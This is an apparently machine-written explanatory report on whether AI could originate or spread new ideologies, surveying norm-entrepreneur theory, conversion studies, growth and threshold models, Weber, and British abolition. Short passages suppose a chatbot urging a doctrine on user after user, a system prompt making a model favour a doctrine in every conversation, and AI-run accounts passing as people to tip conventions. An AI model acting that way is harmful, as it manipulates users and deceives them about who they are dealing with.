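# AI as a source of new ideologies, and what the history of founders and mass movements shows

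## What is a value entrepreneur, and what counts as a new ideology?

An ideology is a connected set of claims, shared by a group of people, about how the world works, what is good and what people should do. This definition covers religions such as Christianity and Islam as well as political doctrines such as liberalism, communism and fascism. Many ideologies began with a small circle of people, sometimes with a single founder, and a few of them went on to shape the lives of hundreds of millions. Historians and social scientists disagree about why those few succeeded. Some emphasize the ideas or the founder's gifts, and some the media that carried the message. Others mainly credit material conditions, meaning economic interests, technology, demography, war and the capacity of states.

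Until recently, every author of an ideology was human. AI systems can now write moral and political doctrines, argue for them in private conversation and pass them on to other AI systems. This raises the question of whether AI could help create new ideologies, and whether it would do so as human founders did. Sociologists, lawyers and political scientists developed most of the terms needed to discuss this question, using them to describe human campaigners.

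### Values, norms and ideologies

A value is a standard by which people judge what is good or important, such as equality, purity or national independence. A norm is more specific because it concerns conduct. Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, report general agreement that a norm is a "standard of appropriate behavior for actors with a given identity". Sunstein (1996), in *Social Norms and Social Roles*, defines norms more roughly as social attitudes of approval and disapproval about what people ought to do. A norm need not be admirable on either definition. Slaveholders and many people who owned no slaves believed that slavery was appropriate, and Finnemore and Sikkink point out that it could not have existed without that belief.

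Unlike a single norm, an ideology combines many norms with an account of the world that explains why they hold. A communist who objects to private ownership of factories can usually back the objection with a theory of class and history, and the same theory leads to positions on wages, religion and war.

A mass movement is a large group of people acting together over time for a shared doctrine or cause. Ideologies and mass movements often go together, but either can exist alone. A philosophy with a few hundred readers may be a complete ideology without a movement. The campaign for women's suffrage was a movement for one demand, and people with very different ideologies could support it.

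Changing someone's view on one issue is a much smaller change than changing their value system. Views, values and conduct can be only loosely connected, as Sunstein illustrates with an invented Californian called John Jones. Jones considers himself an environmentalist, votes accordingly and favours mandatory recycling, yet does not recycle. He also supports feminist policies but does less than his share of the housework, which he admits is unfair. If an argument changed Jones's mind about recycling policy, we would learn little about what he values and even less about what he will do. Adopting a new value system should change his judgments on issues nobody had argued with him about, the reasons he gives, his conduct, and whom he regards as being on his side, and these changes should last. An experiment that records opinion on a single policy before and after a conversation cannot detect most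 of these changes.

### Moral entrepreneurs and norm entrepreneurs

The American sociologist Howard Becker introduced the term "moral entrepreneur" in 1963. His book *Outsiders* starts from the observation that all social groups make rules and sometimes try to enforce them. Becker concluded that groups create deviance by making the rules whose breach counts as deviant, and those rules need someone to make them (The Open University reproduces the passage on deviance in its teaching material). Pozen's *We Are All Entrepreneurs Now* (2008), a history of such terms, describes the two types of moral entrepreneur that Becker distinguished.

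Rule creators are people so disturbed by some evil that they cannot rest until there is a rule against it. Becker's model was the crusading reformer, who holds an absolute ethic and thinks any means are justified. Abolitionists and prohibitionists are examples. Some crusaders stop when they have won, while others come to enjoy the work and look for another cause. Rule enforcers, such as the police during Prohibition, administer a rule once it exists. *Moral Entrepreneurship Revisited* (2015), a study of police officers who monitor cannabis shops in Rotterdam, says that *Outsiders* portrays enforcers as less naive and more pragmatic than creators. Pozen doubts that enforcers deserve to be called entrepreneurs, and notes that later scholars almost always mean the creators when they use the term.

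The judge and legal scholar Richard Posner used the same term differently in the late 1990s. His moral entrepreneurs are people with the power to change moral intuitions, which they do by mixing appeals to self-interest with appeals to emotion. They can succeed when material conditions change and a society's moral code lags behind. The entrepreneur then offers a code that fits the new conditions better, much as an arbitrageur exploits a gap in prices. Posner also argued that academic philosophers, who rely on reasoning, do not change how people behave. Pozen records that numerous reviewers rejected this claim. The dispute matters for AI systems because they can produce arguments in unlimited quantity, although text can also carry emotional appeals.

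Sunstein's "norm entrepreneurs" are people interested in changing social norms. He argues that they sometimes succeed quickly because people often comply in public with norms they dislike in private, to avoid the disapproval that open defiance brings. Each of them would welcome a change, but nobody wants to go first, so the social order looks solid but is fragile. Norm entrepreneurs can exploit this hidden discontent by signalling their own commitment, building coalitions and reducing the penalties for defiance. The published version of the essay, which Pozen quotes, adds a fourth tactic, making compliance with the new norm seem more beneficial.

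As defying a norm gets easier, more people do it, which makes it easier still. Sunstein calls this a norm bandwagon. At the tipping point, people start to disapprove of those who follow the old norm. He calls a whole society's rapid shift towards new norms a norm cascade, and his examples include the end of apartheid in South Africa and the fall of communism in Eastern Europe. In these cases, widespread opposition already existed and came into the open. The founder of a new ideology often has the harder task of creating convictions that people did not have before. Sunstein's mechanism helps with that only indirectly, to the extent that the norms people follow in public eventually affect what they think in private.

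Sunstein popularized the term "norm entrepreneur" but did not coin it. Pozen traces it to the political scientist John Mueller, who used it at a conference in May 1993, and finds "transnational moral entrepreneurs" in a 1990 article by Ethan Nadelmann. The two terms developed almost independently. Pozen found no writer who had tried to distinguish moral entrepreneurs from norm entrepreneurs, and says that moral entrepreneurs are presumably a subset of norm entrepreneurs, since morals are one kind of social norm.

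This report uses "value entrepreneur" as an umbrella term for a person or group that introduces a new set of values and works to get others to adopt it. The term is not established. It does not appear even in Pozen's list of labels that scholars proposed and few others took up, which includes "cultural entrepreneur", "idea entrepreneur" and "intellectual entrepreneur". Existing terms mostly describe campaigns over particular norms. The legal scholar Robert Ellickson, for instance, defined norm entrepreneurs as specialists who campaign to change such norms. A broader term is needed for figures like Marx and Muhammad, who offered much more than changes to particular norms.

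The term "value entrepreneur" implies neither approval nor success. Posner counted Hitler as a moral entrepreneur, along with Jesus and Abraham Lincoln, and other legal scholars have made the same point about Osama bin Laden and the Hutu leaders who incited the Rwandan genocide. But Posner seems to have reserved his label for those who succeed, remarking that people tend to dismiss the rest as cranks. That restriction would be a mistake in a study of causes. Someone who studies only successful founders cannot tell whether their methods made the difference, because founders who failed may have used the same ones.

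### The life cycle of a norm

The political scientists Finnemore and Sikkink place norm entrepreneurs in a three-stage sequence. They write about international norms, so the actors who adopt or reject them are mostly states.

In the first stage, emergence, norm entrepreneurs try to persuade a critical mass of states. Their motives are often hard to explain without empathy, altruism or belief in the cause. They need an organisation to work from, and they must name and dramatise the issue so that others recognise it. Henry Dunant, a Swiss banker, saw the battle of Solferino in 1859 and afterwards helped to found what became the International Committee of the Red Cross. He and his colleagues had to persuade military commanders that captured medical staff were not spoils of war. Their position became treaty law in the first Geneva Convention.

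Finnemore and Sikkink call the second stage the cascade, a term they borrow from Sunstein. Persuasion matters less in this stage than pressure from peers. States adopt the norm because they want legitimacy, they want to belong, or their leaders want to be well thought of. The Red Cross remained active in this stage, helping states teach the new rules to their soldiers and publicising violations. In the third stage, internalisation, people take the norm for granted and stop debating it, as has largely happened with women's right to vote. This happens in large part through professional training and habit.

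Finnemore and Sikkink propose that norms rarely start to spread quickly before about a third of states have adopted them. Women's suffrage is the example with the best data. After the Seneca Falls Conference of 1848, it took more than eighty years for twenty states, about a third of all states at the time, to give women the vote. Some forty-eight more did so in the two decades after 1930. Before 1930 no country adopted women's suffrage without strong pressure from suffrage organisations at home, but afterwards countries did so without it. The campaign against anti-personnel land mines fits the same pattern. About a third of states supported a ban by May 1997, and many more followed within months.

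The one-third figure is a pattern seen in a handful of cases, not a law. Finnemore and Sikkink concede that nobody has explained why tipping happens or how to predict where it will. Many norms never reach a tipping point. Temperance did not, despite a powerful international campaign that shared many organisers with the suffrage campaign. Some sixty governments deciding on one norm is also very different from millions of individuals taking up a whole doctrine. In both cases, though, late adopters join for different reasons than early ones. The first followers of a doctrine may be persuaded by it, while the last may hardly have considered it.

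### Originating, organising and spreading

Founding an ideology involves at least three jobs, which more than one person can share, though people tend to speak of a single founder. One is originating the doctrine. Another is organising the followers, which means recruiting them, assigning tasks, raising money and settling quarrels. A third is spreading the doctrine to people who have never met the organisers.

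Communism shows the division. Karl Marx, with Friedrich Engels, originated the doctrine in works such as the *Communist Manifesto* of 1848. Vladimir Lenin organised a disciplined party of professional revolutionaries, which seized power in Russia in 1917, more than three decades after Marx's death. Party newspapers, first *Iskra* and later *Pravda*, spread the message to workers who would never read *Capital*. The roles overlapped somewhat, since Marx also helped to lead an international workers' association and Lenin also revised the doctrine. Scholars still dispute how widely people would read Marx today if Lenin had failed.

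*Social Entrepreneurs Are Visionaries but Not Wizards*, an opinion article on charitable work in The Chronicle of Philanthropy, makes a similar argument about reform in general. It says that virtually every great social breakthrough of modern times needed an inventor, people to spread and refine the new practice, and people to fight the status quo. It adds that there is little evidence that the inventor provides even the first spark. That is probably too strong for doctrines, which somebody has to formulate, but the general point is sound. One person can write a doctrine given some time, and most doctrines go no further. Holding thousands of followers together is much harder, and some leaders managed it only through what the sociologist Max Weber called charismatic authority, obedience that rests on a leader's perceived extraordinary qualities. An AI system that writes excellent doctrine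 may therefore have done only the easiest part of starting a movement.

### Where AI could come in

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system trained on text to produce text, and it powers chatbots. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a developer or operator gives the model before the user writes anything. An AI agent is an LLM that plans and uses tools to act, and it often has a memory file and contact with other agents.

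An AI system could be the author of a doctrine if, for example, a user asked a chatbot how people ought to live and received a worked-out system of values that no person had composed. The model would have drawn on human writing, but Marx drew on Hegel and the British economists, so borrowing alone does not rule out authorship. A model that only writes a doctrine is not a value entrepreneur, though, because it has done nothing to get the doctrine adopted. If the user then campaigns for it, the user is the value entrepreneur. If the model itself urges the doctrine on one user after another, the term fits the model, whether or not it has anything like the conviction of Becker's crusader.

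AI could also be the tool of a human founder. The person supplies the values and the purpose, and the model drafts and translates tracts and answers doubters one at a time, which a pamphlet could not do. A founder who runs a chatbot could put the doctrine into its system prompt, so that it favors the doctrine in every conversation. This role has the most historical precedent, since founders have always used the media of their day.

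Lastly, an AI system could belong to a population of agents in which a doctrine arises. As the agents exchange messages, they come to share beliefs or rules that no agent or human planned. This doesn't fit easily with the scholarship on human campaigners. Finnemore and Sikkink insist that norms "do not appear out of thin air" and that committed agents build them. But the same article describes a slower route, in which new procedures and repeated dealings lead to gradual, inadvertent convergence on shared norms. Shared norms might arise by either route among AI agents, with or without one of them campaigning.

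Real cases may well mix these positions. A person could ask an LLM for a doctrine, rewrite half of it, and have a group of agents promote it online, altering it further as they go. It would then be hard to say who the author was, but still possible to ask who originated each part, who organised the followers and who spread the doctrine.

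## How does a value system grow from a small circle to millions?

A doctrine with a few dozen followers can reach millions without any dramatic event if it keeps gaining more followers than it loses. Scholars have worked out the growth figures most fully for early Christianity.

### Slow growth that compounds

The sociologist Rodney Stark asked in *Conversion and Christian Growth*, the opening chapter of *The Rise of Christianity* (1996), how fast the church had to grow to become as large as it did. Historians since antiquity had assumed there must have been mass conversions, but Stark distrusted the ancient figures. The Acts of the Apostles gives a figure of 5,000 believers at a time when Jerusalem probably had no more than 20,000 inhabitants. Modern figures can be even less accurate. In 1984 a Toronto magazine reported 10,000 Hare Krishna members in the city, but researchers who checked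 found 80.

Stark assumed 1,000 Christians in AD 40. Some historians put Christians at about a tenth of the Roman Empire, or 6 million people, around the year 300. Growth of 40% a decade, about 3.4% a year, connects the two numbers. After *n* decades there are 1,000 × 1.4ⁿ Christians:

| Year | Christians | Share of an empire of 60 million |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1,000 | 0.002% |
| 100 | 7,500 | 0.01% |
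| 200 | 218,000 | 0.4% |
| 250 | 1.2 million | 2% |
| 300 | 6.3 million | 10.5% |
| 350 | 33.9 million | 56% |

At this rate, the historian Bart Ehrman explains in *The Rate of Christian Growth*, every ten Christians have to win four more people in ten years. Mormon membership grew slightly faster, by an average of 44% a decade between 1840 and 1980, according to *Testing Stark's Thesis*. So Christianity could have become the majority religion without miracles or mass conversions. The table shows why such growth looks sudden. The same rate adds 400 people in the first decade and nearly 10 million in the last, so a surge in the late third century needs no special cause.

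Stark chose the growth rate to fit the endpoints, so the arithmetic cannot show that growth was steady. Small changes in the rate also make a large difference over three centuries. At 30% a decade there would have been 3.4 million Christians in 350, and at 50% there would have been 288 million, almost five times the population of the empire. In *Playing with the Numbers of Christians*, Ehrman prefers to start from the roughly 20 followers whom the New Testament describes soon after the crucifixion, which requires growth of 56% a decade to reach 6 million by 312. He also doubts that the rate was constant. According to the Patheos summary of his view, *How Did Christianity Grow from 20 people to 30 million*, it was around 300% a decade until the apostle Paul died, then fell to perhaps 60% for the rest of the century. After 312 the church also had the emperor Constantine's support, so the last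 row of the table doesn't show how a movement grows without state support.

Turchin, who has modelled religious conversion, points to another assumption, that existing members convert new ones. Growth compounds only because each new member also recruits others. Print and radio made growth less dependent on this personal recruitment, and a chatbot that talks to millions of people could reduce that dependence further.

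### Conversion through friends

Stark had watched people win converts three decades before he wrote about Rome. *Becoming a World-Saver* (Lofland and Stark, 1965) describes a small group on the American West Coast whose members expected God to restore the world to the state of the Garden of Eden by 1967. The paper changes all the names, but the Encyclopedia of Religion and Society identifies the group as the early Unification Church. A missionary called Miss Lee in the paper brought the doctrine from Korea in 1959 and won five committed followers in two years. Lofland and Stark observed the group from early 1962 to mid-1963, by which time it had 21 converts. They also interviewed relatives, workmates and people who had taken an interest but never joined.

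John Lofland and Rodney Stark concluded that a convert had to meet seven conditions, each of which narrowed the pool of possible converts. Before meeting the group, the person felt acute and lasting tension, tended to see problems in religious terms, and was already looking for a new religion. The person then met the group at a turning point, such as a move or a failed exam, formed an emotional bond with a member, and had no close friends or relatives outside the group who discouraged them from joining. People who met these six conditions became "verbal converts", who sincerely professed the doctrine but did little for it. They became "total converts", who gave the group their time and wages, only if they also met the seventh condition, daily contact with committed members.

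Converts usually formed attachments to members before they accepted the doctrine. Lofland and Stark describe conversion as "coming to accept the opinions of one's friends", and most of the first converts already knew each other as neighbours, spouses or workmates. Lester, a graduate student, was still finding flaws in the doctrine weeks after he had turned his life over to Miss Lee. Ties to people outside the group could be just as strong. One newly married student left in tears because his wife could not accept the group, although he still thought its message was probably true. He stopped believing it only months later.

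This study covers one tiny group, with full information on only 15 converts. Lofland and Stark admit that many people who never join anything have worse troubles than these converts had, which makes tension a poor predictor. People may also have befriended members because they already leaned towards the doctrine, and observation alone cannot rule this out. Snow and Phillips critically reassessed the model in *The Lofland-Stark Conversion Model* (1980), where they called it the most refined and widely cited in the sociology of conversion. According to an encyclopedia entry by Breschel, Lofland later maintained that it was only an example of how to build a model for a particular movement.

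### Why one contact is seldom enough

Someone who joins an unpopular movement may lose friends, money or a job. Several acquaintances who have joined are harder to dismiss as cranks than one, and they also offer company and help to anyone who follows them. Centola and Macy (2007), in *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties*, use the term complex contagion for things people adopt only after multiple sources affirm them, and include high-risk social movements among their examples. News and diseases are simple contagions, which can spread through a single contact.

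The difference affects which social networks help a doctrine grow. Long ties, which link people in otherwise separate circles, carry news quickly. But *The Theory of Complex Contagions* explains that a person who hears an idea through a long tie has nobody nearby to back it up. Beliefs that require sacrifice should therefore spread better in clusters where people's friends know each other. Damon Centola tested this in a 2010 online experiment on health behaviour. According to MIT News, people needed to hear a new idea several times before they changed ingrained habits, and the overlapping ties in clusters supplied that repetition.

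Others dispute how widely this holds. *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions* (2018) finds instead that long ties speed up spread in models where a few people adopt by chance, before enough of their contacts have. Wan, Riedl and Lazer (2025), in *Diffusion of complex contagions is shaped by a trade-off*, describe a trade-off between the reinforcement that clusters provide and the reach that they lack. The reinforcement effect seems to be real. In a countrywide experiment described in *Complex Contagion in Social Networks*, Lee, Lazer and Riedl (2025) encouraged either one or two of a person's friends, chosen at random, to share a coupon for mobile data, and they report causal evidence of complex contagion. Reinforcement probably matters more for a creed that demands sacrifices than for a coupon, which costs its user almost nothing.

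### Thresholds and cascades

People also respond to the total number who have joined. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, defines a person's threshold as the proportion of a group that person would need to see join before joining too. His main example is a riot, but he intends the model for any yes-or-no choice whose advantages and disadvantages depend on how many others make it, such as going on strike or joining a political party.

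In a hypothetical crowd of 100 people, each person will join a riot once a certain number of others are rioting. That threshold is 0 for one person, 1 for another, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. The person with threshold 1 sees one rioter and joins, which makes two, enough for the person with threshold 2. This continues until all 100 are rioting.

If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, the first rioter still breaks the window, but nobody is willing to be the second, and the riot ends with one participant. The two crowds are almost identical, yet Granovetter expects newspapers to report a mob of radicals in one case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the other.

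In general, let *r(t)* be the share of the group that has joined by step *t*, and let *F(x)* be the share whose threshold is *x* or lower. Then

*r(t + 1) = F(r(t))*

and the process stops when *F(r) = r*. The result can jump even when thresholds follow a bell curve. Granovetter sets the average threshold of 100 people at 25 and gradually increases the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the thresholds are. The final number of rioters creeps up to about six. Then, at a standard deviation of roughly 12.2, it leaps to nearly 100.

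Luck matters too. Suppose crowds of 100 form at random in a city where thresholds are spread evenly from 0% to 99%. Granovetter calculated that 37% of these crowds contain nobody with a threshold of 0, and another 14% contain exactly one such person but nobody with a threshold of 1. So about half of the crowds produce one rioter or none. If movements work in a similar way, a doctrine's failure is weak evidence that it lacked appeal.

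Granovetter takes people's preferences as given. His model could represent persuasion as a lowering of thresholds, but the effect would depend on whose threshold fell. In the crowd that stalled at one rioter, lowering one person's threshold from 2 to 1 would lead everybody to riot, while lowering another's from 80 to 70 would still leave only one rioter.

### Why revolutions take people by surprise

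Nobody can see other people's thresholds, and under a repressive government people have good reason to hide them. The economist Timur Kuran calls it preference falsification when people express a preference in public that differs from the one they hold in private. Sunstein's account of fragile norms relies on the same concealment. Kuran's *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989) models each person as weighing the rewards of siding with the government or the opposition against the discomfort of betraying their real views. The rewards for siding with either one grow with the number of people who publicly support it. A small event that makes the opposition look slightly larger can therefore lead a few people to support it openly, and their example brings out more.

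This explains why even well-informed people failed to foresee some revolutions. Early in 1917, Lenin predicted in a speech in Switzerland that his generation would not live to see the revolution in Russia, but the tsar fell within weeks. Sixteen months before Iran's monarchy fell, CIA analysts judged in a study that the Shah's position was very secure. Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution, told close associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would survive. Such revolutions look inevitable afterwards because people can at last voice their grievances and historians have plenty of causes to choose from.

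Kuran describes leaders as people with an exceptional ability to detect and expose a government's weakness, which is a different talent from writing doctrine. His account also implies that a crowd's size is a poor measure of its beliefs. Many of the Shah's supporters moved to Khomeini's side as the monarchy's defeat became more likely, without necessarily changing their minds. Kuran suggests that revolutionary governments indoctrinate and repress even people who risked their lives for the revolution because the leaders remember how quickly the last government lost its support. Hidden preferences are hard to measure in advance, so the theory explains surprises much better than it predicts them.

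### How large must a committed minority be?

In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018), Centola, Becker and colleagues tested whether a small group that refuses to give way can change what everyone else does. They randomly assigned 194 people recruited online to ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, group members played in random pairs. Both partners saw the same picture of a face and typed a name for it, earning money if the names matched and losing money if they did not. Players saw only their own and their partners' choices. Every group soon settled on one name.

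The researchers then added confederates who pushed a different name, and compared five pairs of groups. In each pair, confederates made up less than 25% of one group and between 25% and 31% of the other. In the groups with smaller minorities, an average of only 6% of ordinary participants were using the new name at the end. In all five groups with larger minorities, most ordinary participants switched, and in some groups everyone did. In one pair, the group that switched had only one more confederate than the group that didn't.

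The largest minority that failed was 21% of its group and the smallest that succeeded was 25%, so the tipping point in this game lay between the two. Centola and colleagues stress that 25% is not a universal value. In their model it depends partly on how many past rounds people remember. Finnemore and Sikkink's figure of a third of states comes from treaties and laws, and its rough similarity to 25% may be a coincidence. The participants also had no attachment to the name they gave up, and they were paid to agree with each other. The researchers' simulations suggest that a bias towards the old convention would raise the required minority only slightly. But real believers can be as stubborn as the people trying to convert them, and none of the ten groups included a committed minority defending the old name.

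A movement can reach a quarter of a village or an online forum much more easily than a quarter of a whole society, and it could tip one community after another. On Stark's arithmetic, Christians reached that share of the empire only in the 320s, when Constantine already supported them. The minority need not be sincere. Centola and colleagues mention the people whom the Chinese government has reportedly encouraged to steer social media discussions anonymously. AI-run accounts could do this cheaply if others took them for people. Researchers have also looked for tipping points in groups made up entirely of AI agents.

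### Outliving the founder

Many movements begin under the charismatic authority of a founder. *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization* (Weber, 1922) stresses that this authority depends on how followers regard the leader, whatever outsiders may think. Weber lists Joseph Smith, the founder of Mormonism, as an example, though he adds that Smith may have been a deliberate swindler.

Charismatic authority is powerful but unstable. Followers see obedience as a duty, but they are likely to abandon a leader who goes too long without success or without benefiting them. The leader has disciples instead of officials, and the group has no salaries, careers or fixed rules. It lives on gifts or plunder and looks down on earning a regular income.

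Weber argues that no group can last long in this form. A few enthusiasts will devote their lives to the cause without pay, but most followers eventually need to make a living from it and want families and a secure position. The group must therefore replace personal devotion with permanent arrangements, which Weber calls the routinisation of charisma.

Succession is usually the most urgent problem. Followers can search for someone who shows prescribed signs, as Tibetans do for a new Dalai Lama, or rely on oracles or lots. The leader or the closest disciples can name a successor. Charisma can also pass by inheritance, or through a ritual such as anointing or the laying on of hands. Ritual attaches charisma to an office, so that a priest's acts are valid regardless of the priest's character. Swatos considers this perhaps the most important form of routinisation for the study of religion.

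A lasting movement also needs training or tests for recruits, paid positions and a dependable income. In religions, this separates a clergy from the laity who support it. The Mormons, who began with six members according to *The Basis of Mormon Success*, had much of this in place when a mob killed Smith in 1844. A council of apostles took charge, and its head, Brigham Young, led a large part of the membership to Utah. Weber's account draws on examples like these rather than a systematic comparison, so it doesn't show how many movements built the same institutions and still collapsed.

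### Which steps depend on argument?

Formulating the doctrine is the only step that text and argument can accomplish almost alone. They help with every later step, but each also requires something else. The steps that require a friend or several independent adherents are the hardest to classify, because a chatbot can be available at all hours and one operator can run many accounts. Whether people would respond to such chatbots and accounts as Miss Lee's converts responded to her is an empirical question.

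| Step | What text and argument contribute | What people, money and organisation contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Formulating the doctrine | Nearly everything | Time to write |
| Winning the first converts | Answers to doubts | Emotional bonds with members |
| Turning belief into commitment | A way to interpret daily events | Daily contact, often shared housing |
| Spreading to new circles | A message that people can repeat accurately | Several adherents whom each recruit knows |
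| Setting off a cascade | Lower thresholds, and news of how many already agree | People willing to act first in public |
| Overturning a convention | Reasons to hold out | A large enough minority that does not give way |
| Outliving the founder | Scripture and written rules | An accepted successor, trained staff and regular income |

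## Did ideas or material conditions make the great movements?

Growth rates and thresholds describe how a movement spreads, but not why people took up a cause that their grandparents had ignored. Some scholars explain this by the economy, technology and war, and others by the doctrines themselves. Karl Marx and Max Weber wrote the two passages that people in this dispute still quote.

### Foundations and switchmen

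Marx summarized his theory of history, which scholars call historical materialism, in the preface to *A Contribution to the Critique of Political Economy* (1859). He argued that to make a living, people enter into relations of production that do not depend on their will, such as those between landlord and tenant or employer and worker. These relations suit a certain level of the productive forces, which are roughly the technology, skills and resources a society can use. Together, the relations form the economic structure, the "real foundation" on which a legal and political superstructure rises and to which "definite forms of social consciousness" correspond. The productive forces develop until the existing property relations hold them back. An era of social revolution then begins, and sooner or later the superstructure changes too.

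Marx gives doctrines a use, since they are among the ideological forms in which people "become conscious of this conflict and fight it out". But he denies that a period's beliefs explain the period, just as we can't judge a man by his opinion of himself. He adds that humanity sets itself only tasks it can solve, because a problem arises only when the conditions for solving it already exist or are forming. If he is right, a value entrepreneur who arrives before those conditions will fail, however good the doctrine is.

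The theory would be very hard to refute as a general statement, because "sooner or later" sets no deadline and a determined reader can find some correspondence between almost any economy and almost any creed. It becomes testable once someone applies it to a particular movement and names the economic change that produced it.

Weber accepted part of the argument. In an essay on the world religions, he wrote that "material and ideal interests", not ideas, directly govern conduct. But he added that the "world images" created by ideas have very often acted "like switchmen" on a railway, determining the tracks along which interests push people.

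*Classical Sociological Theory* explains that material interests follow fairly directly from a person's position in society, and Marx's model works well for them. Weber's main example of an ideal interest is the quest for salvation, and how people pursue it depends on what they believe about it. Someone who believes in rebirth may withdraw from the world to escape the cycle, while a Calvinist who believes that God has already chosen the saved may work hard and look for signs of being among them.

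Weber didn't think ideas could move a society unaided. *World Views and Carrier Groups* (2018), a conference paper, explains that in his account a world view has no lasting effect without carrier groups, and that these groups often change it. Weber associated Confucianism with scholarly officials, for instance, and early Buddhism with wandering monks. He and Marx therefore disagree less than their followers sometimes suggest. They differ mainly on whether a society with the same interests and conditions could have developed differently under different ideas.

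### Why Britain abolished slavery

Parliament banned the British slave trade in 1807 and voted in 1833 to free nearly 800,000 slaves in the colonies. For a century most British historians treated abolition as a victory for conscience. Eric Williams gave the classic material explanation in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944). According to Digital History's *Was slavery the engine of economic growth?*, he argued that economic self-interest ended slavery, and only after people came to see slavery as an obstacle to industrial progress.

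Williams argued that Britain's Caribbean colonies began an irreversible decline with the American War of Independence. Poor soil, debt and inefficient labour left them dependent on a protected British market, which they oversupplied with sugar. He credited the abolitionists with brilliant propaganda but saw the cause of abolition as economic: "Overproduction in 1807 demanded abolition".

Drescher (1977), in *Econocide*, tested the supposed decline with the kind of trade statistics that Williams had used. The historian David Brion Davis described the results in The New York Review of Books in 1988. Trade between Britain and its Caribbean colonies rose sharply in value from the early 1780s to the end of the century. The colonies' share of British overseas trade peaked in the early nineteenth century, and its long decline began well after Parliament had cut off the supply of captives from Africa.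 Britain had also just acquired Trinidad and Demerara, which had rich, uncultivated land, and British colonies produced more than half of the sugar that the North Atlantic countries consumed. Drescher concluded that Britain had acted against its own economic interest.

David Eltis, an economic historian, extended the argument to the decades after 1807. Without new captives, the slave population had fallen by 1834 by about a quarter in the new sugar colonies and a tenth in Jamaica. That raised British planters' costs and helped their competitors in Cuba and Brazil, who continued to import enslaved people. Britain paid its slaveholders £20 million in compensation and spent about £12 million more on suppressing the international slave trade. The planters also had powerful allies. *Capitalism and Slavery revisited*, a Marxist reappraisal of Williams, lists Admiral Nelson, the Duke of Wellington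 and William Gladstone among those implicated in slavery and its defence.

Davis judged that a decade of debate had badly damaged a vital part of Williams's thesis. He also noticed that Drescher had not explained why many people at the time believed the colonies were in decline. Members of Parliament voted on what they believed, so a mistaken belief in decline could still have helped abolition pass.

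Drescher himself attributed abolition to public pressure. He claimed that two-thirds of Manchester's eligible men signed the town's first petition against the slave trade, in the winter of 1787–88. In 1833 almost 1.5 million people signed petitions for emancipation, and one roll nearly half a mile long carried the names of 187,000 women. Signatures for immediate emancipation outnumbered those against it by more than 250 to one. Most of the signatories could not vote and owned nothing in the colonies, so it is hard to see what they stood to gain. But as Davis objected, Drescher never explains why this cause won such support when dozens of other reforms competed for attention.

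Enslaved people also forced Britain to decide on emancipation. In the winter of 1831–32, tens of thousands of them rebelled in Jamaica, and the colonial authorities' reprisals shocked the British public. Williams ended his book by arguing that by 1833 the only choice left was between emancipation from above and from below. That part of his account does not depend on the decline of sugar.

### How capitalism could have shaped the abolitionists' conscience

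Although Williams's argument about decline fails, the economy could still have mattered. Capitalism might have changed what people found intolerable without making slavery unprofitable. The historians Davis, Thomas Haskell and John Ashworth debated how this could have happened.

In *The Problem of Slavery in the Age of Revolution* (1975), Davis pointed out that many leading abolitionists were Quaker merchants, bankers and manufacturers. He argued that treating slavery as a unique evil made the harsh discipline of wage labour at home look acceptable by comparison. He thought the abolitionists were sincere, but that their campaign spread so easily partly because it suited the interests of their class in ways they did not notice.

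Haskell replied in 1985 that class interest was the wrong mechanism. People do not feel responsible for every evil they know about. Most of us do nothing for people starving far away, because we have no routine way of helping and convention does not blame us. Haskell argued that long-distance trade changed this by teaching people to keep promises to strangers and to foresee the remote effects of their actions. Once merchants could manage a cargo on another continent, suffering there began to look like something they could act on. The Netherlands is an obvious difficulty for this argument, because it was among the most commercial societies in Europe but never had a large antislavery movement.

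Ashworth traced opposition to slavery mainly to the growth of wage labour. As more people sold their labour by the day, he argued, they came to insist that the home, the family and the conscience must not be for sale. Slavery violated these limits, since an owner could sell a child away from its mother.

In a 1988 review, Davis moved towards a related view, taking up a remark by Eltis. In the early eighteenth century, employers wanted low wages and harsh vagrancy laws, and some notables even proposed enslaving beggars. By the end of the century, employers were finding that higher wages made people work harder and buy more, often sugar, coffee and tobacco that slaves had grown. Coercion came to look both wrong and unnecessary. Davis thought this belief in free labour could have united workers and employers against slavery in distant colonies without making the abolitionists' convictions any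 less real.

All of these explanations fit the British case, so it is hard to choose between them. They explain why many people were ready to listen, but explain much less about who approached those people or what made them act.

### From Benjamin Lay to a national campaign

Benjamin Lay was a Quaker sailor and shopkeeper, about four feet tall, who had seen slavery firsthand in Barbados. In the 1730s he settled near Philadelphia, where many prosperous Quakers owned slaves. He lived in a cave, made his own clothes and refused anything that slaves had produced. In 1738 he went to the Quakers' yearly meeting with a sword under his cloak and a hollow book that held a bladder of red juice. After denouncing the slave owners present, he ran the sword through the book and spattered them with what looked like blood. Benjamin Franklin printed Lay's book against slave-keeping, and the Quakers expelled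 Lay.

Twenty years later, in 1758, the same yearly meeting began to discipline members who bought or sold slaves. Lay heard the news shortly before he died. It is uncertain how much of the change was his doing, because quieter reformers had been trying to persuade the slaveholders for years. John Woolman visited them one household at a time, and Anthony Benezet, a friend of Lay's, wrote tracts that crossed the Atlantic.

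One of Benezet's books reached Thomas Clarkson, a Cambridge student who in 1785 entered a Latin essay competition on whether it was lawful to enslave people against their will. He won, and on the road to London he decided that if the essay was true, somebody should end what it described. In 1787 he helped found a mostly Quaker committee in London against the slave trade. He then spent years travelling some 35,000 miles from port to port, interviewing sailors, copying muster rolls and buying shackles and thumbscrews to show to audiences. William Wilberforce used the evidence in Parliament.

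Lay was a crusader in Howard Becker's sense, while Clarkson was more of an organiser. Local activists did much to spread the cause. In Manchester, according to research that Davis cites, a committee of manufacturers, clergymen and civic leaders drafted the petition, put it to a large public meeting, and then left copies for signature at eleven pubs, shops and similar places.

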